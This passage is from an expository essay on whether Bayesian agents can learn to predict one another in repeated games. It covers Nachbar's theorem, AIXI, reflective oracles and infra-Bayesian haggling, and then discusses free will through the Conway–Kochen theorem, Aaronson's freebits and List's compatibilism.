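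A larger set of hypotheses doesn't necessarily solve this. Nachbar asks for a set of policies in which each player can learn to predict any opposing policy and also has a best policy. He proves that no beliefs can meet both requirements if the set is "neutral". A neutral set, among other things, doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, includes simple variants of its policies, and contains at least one deterministic version of every randomising policy. The theorem covers repeated two-player games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, if the players care little enough about later rounds. For matching pennies, it holds however patient they are.

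The proof uses the diagonal argument. For any deterministic opener policy in the set, the hider can win every round by running that policy and putting the coin in the box it doesn't open. This counter-policy is only a small variant of the opener's policy, so neutrality puts it in the hider's set. If the opener could learn to predict the counter-policy, its own policy would not be optimal, because it would keep opening the empty box even after learning where the coin was. Randomising doesn't help the opener, because if a randomised policy is optimal, so is each deterministic policy it might end up carrying out, and the set contains one of those.

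Nachbar (1997) published the result, stating that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends it to a larger class of games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, answers that the demands are stronger than necessary, since players need to learn only optimal play and not every policy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, such as the version in which the hider wants the agent to find the coin.

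Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, start from a different assumption, that players are unsure of each other's payoffs because small random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution, disturb those payoffs before play begins. They show that in some very simple games, rational players then almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to an equilibrium. In the coin game, for example, the opener has a reason to randomise only if both boxes are worth exactly the same to it, and the random disturbance gives an exact tie zero probability. Without a tie, the opener has a definite next move. A hider who learned to predict that move would exploit it, which would change what the opener ought to do.

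Players' moves can also settle into the right proportions even though each player is wrong about how the other chooses. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other draws every move from fixed odds, estimates those odds from past moves, and plays the best response. In matching pennies, each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, and in the long run each does play heads half the time. But typically neither player is choosing at random, and an outsider could find patterns in the sequence of moves that both players miss.

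### AIXI and its lesser worlds

The most ambitious way to secure a grain of truth is to include every world that a program could produce. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent with this prior. Its forecast of observations $o$ given actions $a$ is a weighted sum over such worlds,

$$\xi(o_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(o_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the world $\nu$. Simple worlds get more weight, but every world on the list gets some. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under this forecast, looking as far ahead as the rewards matter.

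No program can implement AIXI. Suppose a program could forecast and play optimally against every computable hider who places the coin before the agent chooses. One such hider runs the agent's program to predict which box it will open, then puts the coin in the other box. Since she is computable, the agent's prior gives her some weight, and its forecasts must eventually settle on where she puts the coin. An optimal agent would then open that box. But she never puts the coin in the box the agent opens, so no such program can exist.

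AIXI is therefore more powerful than any world it considers, even though those worlds can be as complex as any program. It can learn to play well against a hider who follows any computable rule, but if the hider is another AIXI, neither has a hypothesis that fits the other. This asymmetry in power differs from the one in an ordinary MDP, where the agent has options and the world doesn't. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

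They illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round $t$, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. Whatever odds a player gives to the possible values of $t$, its best reply is a policy of the same kind, so two such players have a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, the best reply again falls outside the set of policies they consider.

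### Nested models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the circle of mutual prediction at a chosen depth. They begin with a POMDP and add a model of the other agent to the hidden state. The model may be simple, such as fixed probabilities for the other agent's actions, or it may include that agent's beliefs, abilities and rewards. The agent updates the probability it gives each model from what it observes. Two assumptions protect the other agent's independence. No agent can observe another's model directly, or change it except by changing something the other agent observes.

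A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents. A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about agents at levels 0 and 1, and so on.

Their example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1. The growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After anyone opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Two growls from the left make a lone player 97% sure that the tiger is there, but only 95% sure if there is a one-in-five chance that someone else opened a door between the growls. A level-0 player has to accept this loss of certainty as noise. A level-1 player can consider whether the other player has heard enough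 to risk opening a door, and can listen for creaks that would reveal a door opening.

The computation this method requires rises steeply with the agent's level. With $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ may have to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, each hard to solve on its own. The diagonal argument also still applies, because an agent at any finite level can meet a more sophisticated one that it fails to predict.

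Reasoning one level higher doesn't always help either. Suppose a level-0 hider uses box 1 because it is closer. A level-1 opener expects this and opens box 1, so a level-2 hider uses box 2. A level-3 opener therefore opens box 2, and a level-4 hider returns to box 1. In a single round, a level-1 opener would beat this level-4 hider and a level-3 opener would lose. The best-looking box depends on the level at which the players stop, and the theory itself gives no reason to stop at one level rather than another.

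### An oracle that may toss a coin

Reflective oracles allow agents to reason about each other without any fixed depth. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. This one takes a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and answers whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may also consult the oracle, so some questions are indirectly about the oracle's own answers. The rules for a program that always gives an output are:

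- If the probability is greater than $p$, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle's freedom to randomise defeats the diagonal argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $r=1$ and $1-r=0$. If $1-r$ were below 0.5, it would have to answer no every time, making $r=0$ and $1-r=1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $r$ must be 0.5.

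The same reasoning gives the familiar solution of the coin game. Let the opener open box 1 with probability $q$, and let the hider hide the coin there with probability $p$. The opener asks the oracle whether $p$ is above 0.5, and opens box 1 if it says yes. The hider, who wants the opener to miss, asks whether $q$ is below 0.5, and uses box 1 if it says yes. If $p$ were above 0.5, then $q$ would be 1, so $p$ would be 0. If $p$ were below 0.5, then $q$ would be 0, so $p$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $p=0.5$, and a similar argument gives $q=0.5$. Each player takes the better action when there is one, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers when neither action is better.

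Leike and colleagues consider every world that a program with access to such an oracle can produce. They show that such a program can also compute a Bayesian forecast over all these worlds and a best policy against it. An agent with this prior therefore gives some weight to other agents like itself. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for a class that contains every computable policy.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the connection to Kalai and Lehrer, which the 2016 paper had stated without a correct proof. Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are in, and whose beliefs cover this whole class of policies, eventually play almost as in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care very little about later rounds, each player eventually chooses heads with probability close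 to one half.

The solution gets past Nachbar's theorem because the class isn't neutral in his sense. It contains randomising policies with no deterministic version in the class. One of them goes through the list of all programs, and in round $t$ uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program $t$ would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so by a diagonal argument it must disagree with this one in some round. The solution also avoids Foster and Young's result, because the class is too small to allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. In addition, the oracle has some freedom in how it treats programs that never finish, and it can use this to adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are worth exactly the same. This works in theory, though it is hard to see what would produce such exact ties between real players.

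If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players in matching pennies, each convinced that changing its routine would probably mean never earning anything again. In the coin game, the opener might repeat the sequence box 1, box 1, box 2, while the hider always uses box 1. The opener succeeds two thirds of the time. It could succeed every time by staying with box 1, and the hider could do far better by exploiting the sequence, but their beliefs keep both from trying. Thompson sampling prevents this because choosing hypotheses at random makes the players explore enough. The probability that each player is playing close to a best response then approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

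No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce provisional answers that converge on the right ones, though it cannot compute how close they are. Leike and colleagues' procedure assigns approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Otherwise, it moves on to $k+1$ questions with finer precision.

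The more serious drawback is that all the players have to use the same oracle. Suppose the hider wants the opener to succeed, so each asks whether the other will probably use box 1 and follows the answer. All three equilibria of that game are consistent, and different oracles select different ones. If the opener's oracle favours box 1 and the hider's favours box 2, they will miss each other every time, though each confidently expects the other to choose the same box. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A shared oracle partly serves the same purpose as Aumann's common prior.

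### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as given. Meulemans and colleagues instead give each agent a prior over whole universes, which produce the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore learns about itself in the same way that it learns about everything else. These universes resemble Aumann's states of the world, except that the agents needn't share a prior and must learn which universe they are in.

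The agent's actions can now be evidence about what others do. Two agents may come from the same source, as copies of one program do, or may have arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. The universal version of the theory gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

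They have their agents follow evidential decision theory, which uses this information. If two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that its copy will probably do whatever it does. Cooperating is then evidence that the other player will cooperate, so both cooperate, whereas causal decision theory recommends defecting. Suppose, in the coin game, that the opener thinks the hider will use the same box as it does with probability $c$. The opener then expects to find the coin with probability $c$ whichever box it opens. If the hider wants the coin found and $c$ is close to 1, both succeed almost every time without agreeing on a box in advance. If she wants the opener to miss, she expects to succeed with probability $1-c$ whichever box she picks, so knowing that they are alike doesn't help her choose.

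If their priors contain a grain of truth, such agents converge on what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. Those beliefs could be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the result is weaker than it may sound. The theory also requires accepting the evidential side of the dispute about Newcomb's problem, and it still needs a reflective oracle to ensure that the prior contains the agents themselves.

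### Haggling with partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent does not need an exact model of its opponent, because its hypotheses can leave most of the opponent's behaviour unspecified. Kosoy's idea of infra-Bayesian haggling, so far only sketched for a simplified setting, applies this to repeated games. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which limits what the other players may do in certain situations. It sets aside those that experience has contradicted. It then picks one at random from those under which it can expect the most reward, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it. One hypothesis allows any behaviour, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

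In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent scores 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Both agents begin with the hypothesis that they can average close to 3, and defect. Each finds that the other won't let it score that much, and tries for slightly less. If they lower their demands at similar rates, they may end up cooperating most of the time. If one lowers its demands much faster, it may settle for an average of 1 while the other gets as much as 2.5, or both may end up defecting.

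To cooperate, they also have to start at the same moment. Some hypotheses on the list therefore include a password, a particular sequence of moves after which the other player will cooperate for as long as the agent does. Agents that try enough passwords of different lengths should eventually each finish one at the same time.

An agent of this kind provably does at least as well as any true hypothesis on its list guarantees, in the limit where it values the distant future almost as much as the present. It is only a conjecture that two such agents usually reach an outcome that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. The sketch also assumes that no mistake is permanent, which excludes opponents who punish a single defection forever, and it relies on the agent trying the most optimistic hypothesis first.

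In return, the agents need neither a shared oracle nor matching priors. But the simplified version has no probabilistic hypotheses, so it can't describe a hider who randomizes evenly very well. The only hypothesis that fits her allows any behavior, and under it a deterministic opener has no guarantee of finding the coin even once.

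## Whether a world's freedom can be more than randomness

A hypothesis that allows any behaviour fits both a person who makes up her mind each round and a device that tosses a coin. In both cases the past may not determine the next move. If the person is freer than the device, something else must explain why. Perhaps no probability law describes what she does, or perhaps she has options in a way that the device doesn't.

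### What a probability law rules out

Suppose a device picks a box independently each round, choosing box 1 with probability 0.4. Nothing in the past determines where the coin will be next, but the number of times the device uses box 1 over many rounds is almost fixed. Over 10,000 rounds, it will use box 1 about 4,000 times, with a standard deviation of 49. The chance of a total below 3,750 or above 4,250 is less than one in a million.

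Odds that change with the history impose the same kind of limit. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a law gives to box 1 in round $t$, after everything that has happened so far, and let $X_t$ be 1 if the coin is there and 0 if not. If the law is correct, then with probability 1

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(X_t-p_t)\;\to\;0$$

as the number of rounds $n$ grows. A hider who is free of all such laws has no total to keep to. On hearing that a law predicts 4,000 uses of box 1, she may use it 7,000 times or never. If someone works out a new law from that record, she may depart from the new one too.

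But the limit strictly holds only if play never ends. In any finite number of rounds, the device could produce any sequence, although most lopsided ones are extremely unlikely.

### Why no finite record separates choice from chance

Suppose that in ten rounds the coin was in box 1 in rounds 1, 4 and 8, and in box 2 in the others. Four hypotheses about the hider give this record the following probabilities:

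| Hypothesis | Probability of the record |
|---|---|
| Fresh draw each round, with probability 0.4 for box 1 | 0.0018 |
| Fair toss each round | 0.0010 |
| A schedule that happens to match | 1 |
| Free choice that follows no law | None |

The last row has no number to compare with the others, so evidence can favour one law over another but not free choice over every law. If a hider used box 1 in 7,000 of 10,000 rounds, her total would be 61 standard deviations too high for the law with odds of 0.4. That would refute this law, but it would also suggest one with odds of 0.7. Any record, however long, has a probability of 1 under some law, though perhaps nobody could have stated that law beforehand.

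The agent could count only laws that somebody states in advance. This makes the test fairer, but after any number of rounds only finitely many laws have failed it. A free hider can also produce any record, including one that looks exactly like coin tosses.

A world might also be undetermined by its past without involving chance. In *The Free Will Function*, Hossenfelder (2012) imagines an agent whose decisions follow the digits of a number unknown to observers, read backwards from a very distant digit. A hider could follow binary digits in this way, choosing box 1 for a 1 and box 2 for a 0. Hossenfelder argues that no record of past choices, however long, would reveal the next one. She treats the function as a basic law of nature, which nothing earlier causes.

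Her example shows that something can be undetermined by the past without being random. But the hider isn't lawless, because the function fixes every move, as a schedule would.

### Conway and Kochen's theorem

Physics provides an argument that some events are not determined by the past. In *The Free Will Theorem*, the mathematicians Conway and Kochen (2006) proved that if experimenters have a little free will, so do elementary particles. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) rebuilt the proof on a weaker assumption. In both papers, a choice or response is free if it is not a function of the past, meaning that no rule could determine it from everything that happened earlier.

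The theorem concerns particles that physicists call "spin 1". Measuring the square of such a particle's spin along any direction gives either 0 or 1. Experimenter A measures particle $a$ along three perpendicular directions $x$, $y$ and $z$. Far away, experimenter B measures particle $b$ along one direction $w$. The 2008 proof has three axioms:

- **SPIN:** Measurements along three perpendicular directions give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
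- **TWIN:** It is possible to prepare pairs of particles that give the same answer whenever the experimenters measure them along the same direction.
- **MIN:** If the experiments are too far apart for light to pass between them in time, each experimenter can freely choose directions, and neither particle's response depends on the other experimenter's choice.

SPIN and TWIN are predictions of quantum mechanics. MIN relies on relativity, in which the order of two such distant events depends on the observer's motion. For some observers, $a$'s response comes before B's choice, and a later choice can't move a spot that has already appeared on a screen. In place of MIN, the 2006 version assumed that information has a maximum speed.

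B chooses from 33 directions, a set due to the physicist Asher Peres. To construct it, turn a cube by 45 degrees about each of its three main axes in turn, and take the symmetry axes of the three turned cubes. A chooses from 40 perpendicular triples. In 16 of these, all three directions are among the 33. Each of the other 24 completes a perpendicular pair from the 33 with an extra direction. The proof then goes as follows:

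1. Suppose that both responses are functions of the past. Then $a$'s response is $\theta_a(x,y,z,w;\alpha)$ and $b$'s is $\theta_b(x,y,z,w;\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are everything else in the past that matters.
2. By MIN, $w$ makes no difference to $a$'s response, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ make none to $b$'s. This leaves $\theta_a(x,y,z;\alpha)$ and $\theta_b(w;\beta)$.
3. Hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. Since B may still choose any of the 33 directions, $\theta_b$ is now a list with a 0 or 1 for each.
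4. By TWIN, $a$'s answers must match this list wherever the directions coincide.
5. By SPIN, the list must therefore have exactly one 0 in each of the 16 complete triples, and never a 0 for both directions in a perpendicular pair.
6. No such list exists.

The last step is a version of a result that Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. A 0 forces a 1 on every perpendicular direction, and two 1s in a triple force a 0 on the third direction. If we begin with the cube's main axes and follow these forced values, we eventually reach two perpendicular directions that must both be 0.

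The proof still holds with small errors. Any list must fail on at least one of the 40 triples, so if A chooses among the triples evenly, responses fixed by a list should violate SPIN or TWIN at least once in every 40 experiments. Conway and Kochen calculate that quantum mechanics predicts fewer than one violation in 800, even if the directions are up to a degree off. They offer this as a thought experiment. A human decision takes at least a tenth of a second, in which light travels almost 20,000 miles, so Earth is too small for two people to carry out the experiment.

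In the coin game, a hider following a list made in advance could always appear to be making a new draw each round. Such a list can't account for the behavior of twinned particles, because the same list would have to supply the measurement results in two distant places.

### Whether chance explains the result

Conway and Kochen don't think the particles are merely random. In the 2006 paper they consider a theory in which random numbers help to produce the particles' responses. Even if the numbers appear only as needed, they write, "it will plainly make no difference to let them be given in advance". The responses are then functions of the past, which the theorem rules out. They conclude that "free behavior can be twinned, while random behavior cannot".

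Tumulka (2006), in *Comment on "The Free Will Theorem"*, replied with a counterexample, a theory he had already published in which matter consists of random flashes at points in space and time. The odds of the flashes depend on both experimenters' settings, so the flashes could be fixed in advance only if the settings were available in advance too. Conway and Kochen answered in 2008 that the settings aren't needed in advance, because one could prepare a random sequence for each of the $40\times33=1{,}320$ possible pairs of settings and use the right one after the experimenters have chosen.

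Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, found the mistake in this answer. Finding the right sequence takes both experimenters' choices, so each particle's response would depend on a choice made far away, which MIN forbids. They also give a simple random law that satisfies all three axioms. The table shows its odds when B's direction is the same as A's first direction, and when it differs from all three of A's:

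| $a$'s response | Same as first: $b$ gives 0 | Same as first: $b$ gives 1 | All different: $b$ gives 0 | All different: $b$ gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

In both cases A sees each response with probability 1/3, and B sees a 1 with probability 2/3. Neither experimenter's choice affects the odds at the other end, yet they always get the same answer for the same direction. Random behaviour can therefore match at both ends, provided that a single draw at the time of the experiment determines both responses.

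This defence depends on reading MIN as a condition on probabilities. Kochen suggested to Tumulka that the actual response, and not only its probability, must be independent of the distant choice. Goldstein and colleagues couldn't see why a theory based on chance should meet that condition, or exactly what it would mean. Their objection seems right, because if the response is a fresh random draw, there is no fact about which response the same draw would have given under another setting.

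The dispute also shows the limits of Stuart Armstrong's proof that all the randomness in a POMDP can be moved into its initial state. The proof still works if we treat both experimenters as one agent who picks all four directions, because a hidden table can have an entry for each combination. But it doesn't show that each particle can have its own table that can be read without knowing the other experimenter's choice.

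So timing can matter, but fresh randomness is enough. Tumulka doubts that there is a third class of theories, neither deterministic nor random, and has "little idea" what it could be. In *Free Will in a Quantum World?*, the philosopher Allori considers the suggestion that the particles' freedom is randomness limited by the axioms, and replies that limited randomness is still randomness. A puppet whose strings jerk at random within limits still doesn't control its movements.

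Conway and Kochen admit that they can't give an operational definition of either "free" or "random". To show that their axioms are consistent, they imagine a being called Janus who decides the particles' responses. They let him use either "a truly random coin, or his own free will", and the responses satisfy the axioms in both cases.

A decision model can represent these particles with an ordinary table of probabilities for each combination of settings. The theorem limits how a modeller may explain the table but gives no reason to remove the probabilities.

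### Whether the theorem assumes what it proves

Conway and Kochen's theorem assumes that experimenters' choices are not functions of the past, which already contradicts determinism. The philosopher Christian Wüthrich says that the theorem begs the question about indeterminism, and Allori says that it begs the question about free will. Conway and Kochen anticipated a similar charge with a joke about a simpleton who sees an angler catch a bass with a minnow and says, "I saw you put the fish in!" They reply that they use a tiny amount of human freedom to derive the freedom of particles all over the universe.

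A better reply is to weaken the assumption. In *Constraints on determinism*, Cator and Landsman (2014) let the state of the world determine the experimenters' settings as well as the particles' responses. Freedom here means only that every combination of settings can occur with every hidden state of the particles. This is compatible with determinism, but adding suitable versions of the three axioms to the two still leads to a contradiction. In *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem*, Landsman (2016) identifies this assumption with a form of free will that the philosopher David Lewis thought possible in a deterministic world. He concludes that the theorem challenges Lewis's position but doesn't establish the stronger freedom that Conway and Kochen had in mind.

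A determinist can still deny the independence. Particles with a certain hidden state might exist only when the experimenters are going to choose certain settings. In the coin game, the hider's list would always suit the boxes the agent will open, although neither has any information about the other. Physicists call such theories superdeterministic. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) presents an argument that the loss of freedom would be limited. An experimenter couldn't have measured those particular particles with another setting, but would still be free to do many other things. Tumulka, despite his other criticisms, rejects superdeterministic theories because they need a conspiracy in the initial conditions of the universe.

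*On the Free Will Theorem* (Kochen, 2022) gives a proof that doesn't rely on an experimenter's free choice. Suppose that $\theta_b$ exists. B has a computer with 40 keys, one for each triple, and presses them in order. For each key, the screen shows the three answers that $\theta_b$ predicts. B stops at the first prediction that doesn't consist of two 1s and a 0, and measures that triple. Such a prediction must exist, because no list works for all 40. By SPIN the particle gives two 1s and a 0, so the prediction is wrong. B follows a fixed procedure that a machine could carry out.

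This removes the free experimenter but still requires independence. To get a prediction for every key, Kochen varies the directions while holding the rest of the past fixed. A determinist can object that the actual past leads to only one measurement, and that no rule needs to be right about measurements that could never have happened. The 2006 paper gives a reason to resist this objection. Physical theories since Descartes have normally allowed arbitrary initial conditions, and Conway and Kochen show that no theory of that kind can predict all the responses if their axioms hold.

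The theorem therefore makes a good case that some events are undetermined by the past, for anyone who accepts its axioms and the independence of the settings. Someone who prefers determinism can give up MIN, as the physicist David Bohm's theory does. Goldstein and colleagues add that John Bell's work in 1964 and several later papers had already implied the result for deterministic theories. Quantum mechanics still gives the probabilities of the particles' responses, so the theorem doesn't suggest that the particles are lawless.

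### Freedom that no odds describe

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a more demanding kind of freedom in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He starts from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that no single probability distribution describes. A radioactive atom isn't free in this sense because physicists know the odds of its decay, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. Aaronson asks whether some human choices might be so unpredictable that no outside observer could work out reliable odds for them.

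Aaronson suggests that such choices could originate in the initial state of the universe. Some microscopic quantum states, which he calls "freebits", might have survived since then without leaving any record elsewhere. If one of them affected a nerve cell, the brain might amplify the effect until it changed a decision. A predictor couldn't make a perfect copy of the state first, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect copying of unknown states. He says science could refute this possibility, for example by building a machine that scans people without harming them and then gives reliable odds for what they will do.

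A Bayesian can object that an agent may assign a probability to anything, such as 0.5 to each box, and bet accordingly. But this number would express the agent's opinion, and Aaronson claims that nothing in physics would make it more accurate than 0.3 or 0.8. His claim holds only if the initial state has no correct odds either, and a future theory might supply some.

Another doubt is whether unpredictability amounts to freedom. The weather might amplify the same microscopic states, but few people think a storm chooses its path. Aaronson discusses this objection, along with the case of a computer program that takes input from an unpredictable gerbil. He regards unpredictability as at most a necessary condition for free will, so a storm could be unpredictable without being free. This answers the objection but leaves open what else a chooser needs. Hossenfelder points out that an agent wouldn't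 be in charge of random decisions, and the same worry applies to decisions that depend on a stray particle from the early universe.

A successful predicting machine would refute freedom in Aaronson's sense, but the failure of every machine so far would not confirm it, just as a finite record can't establish that a hider follows no law.

A decision model would have to represent a hider with this freedom by an uncertainty set, such as every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, instead of fixed odds. The set would describe the hider herself and not only what the agent doesn't know. Past rounds would narrow the set if the hider had an unknown but constant $p$, but they could never narrow it for this hider. If the limits were real, she would still not be completely lawless, because the share of rounds with the coin in box 1 could keep wandering but couldn't stay below 0.3 or above 0.7 in the long run. Only a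 range from 0 to 1 would remove that constraint.

### Open options in a deterministic world

The philosopher List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that people have genuine alternatives even if physics is deterministic. Suppose that just before the hider acts, her body is in one of two physical states, $u$ or $v$. State $u$ always leads to box 1, and state $v$ always leads to box 2. Her psychological state is the same in both cases. She wants the agent to miss, and she is considering the two boxes. That psychological state therefore has two possible futures, even though each physical state has only one.

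List's example is a diagram of physical histories that never branch. When he groups the physical states into larger cells, the histories of the cells do branch. A system can therefore be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Hossenfelder assumes otherwise when she says that large-scale laws that follow from deterministic small-scale laws must also be deterministic. List's diagram shows that this doesn't hold once a large-scale state combines several small-scale ones.

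The obvious objection is that the second future exists only because psychology leaves out some information. Anyone who knew that the hider was in state $u$ would know that she was going to use box 1. List accepts this, but denies that it makes her options unreal. Whether psychology is deterministic depends on whether one psychological state can lead to several others, so facts about $u$ and $v$ don't belong in the definition. He adds that we should regard something as real if our best explanations can't do without it and it is compatible with the rest of science. Explanations of human behaviour rely on people having options, much as economics relies on unemployment, and neither appears in quantum mechanics.

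Branching alone doesn't distinguish the hider from a tossed coin, because "a coin in the air" also covers many physical states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. List therefore also requires that a free agent have goals and that its intentions cause its actions. He also separates having options from behaving randomly. An option is something an agent could choose, whether or not there is any real chance that it will. A hider with an excellent reason to use box 2 may be certain to use it and still have box 1 as an option.

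Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that the two levels can differ in this way, but says that List doesn't address the traditional problem. People worry about determinism because they want to know whether anyone deserves blame. A theory that explains behaviour by listing options may need only a thin notion of choice, and its success doesn't show that this notion is enough for moral responsibility. Wright also argues that physical facts can limit what we would ordinarily say a person is able to do.

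This objection is serious if we are asking whether to blame the hider for where she puts the coin. It matters less in a decision model, which needs to represent what she could do and how she would respond to a change in payoffs. On List's account, she belongs in the model as a second decision-maker with her own actions and rewards, as in a stochastic game. Unlike a lawless hider, she may be entirely predictable. An agent can also get evidence of her goals by paying her to leave the coin alone and seeing whether she does.

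An MDP leaves out this kind of freedom. Suppose one hider never uses box 1 because it is too far to walk, and another never uses it because someone has nailed it shut. In both cases the probability of box 1 is 0, so the agent faces the same transition probabilities. But in a stochastic game, the first hider has two actions and the second has one.
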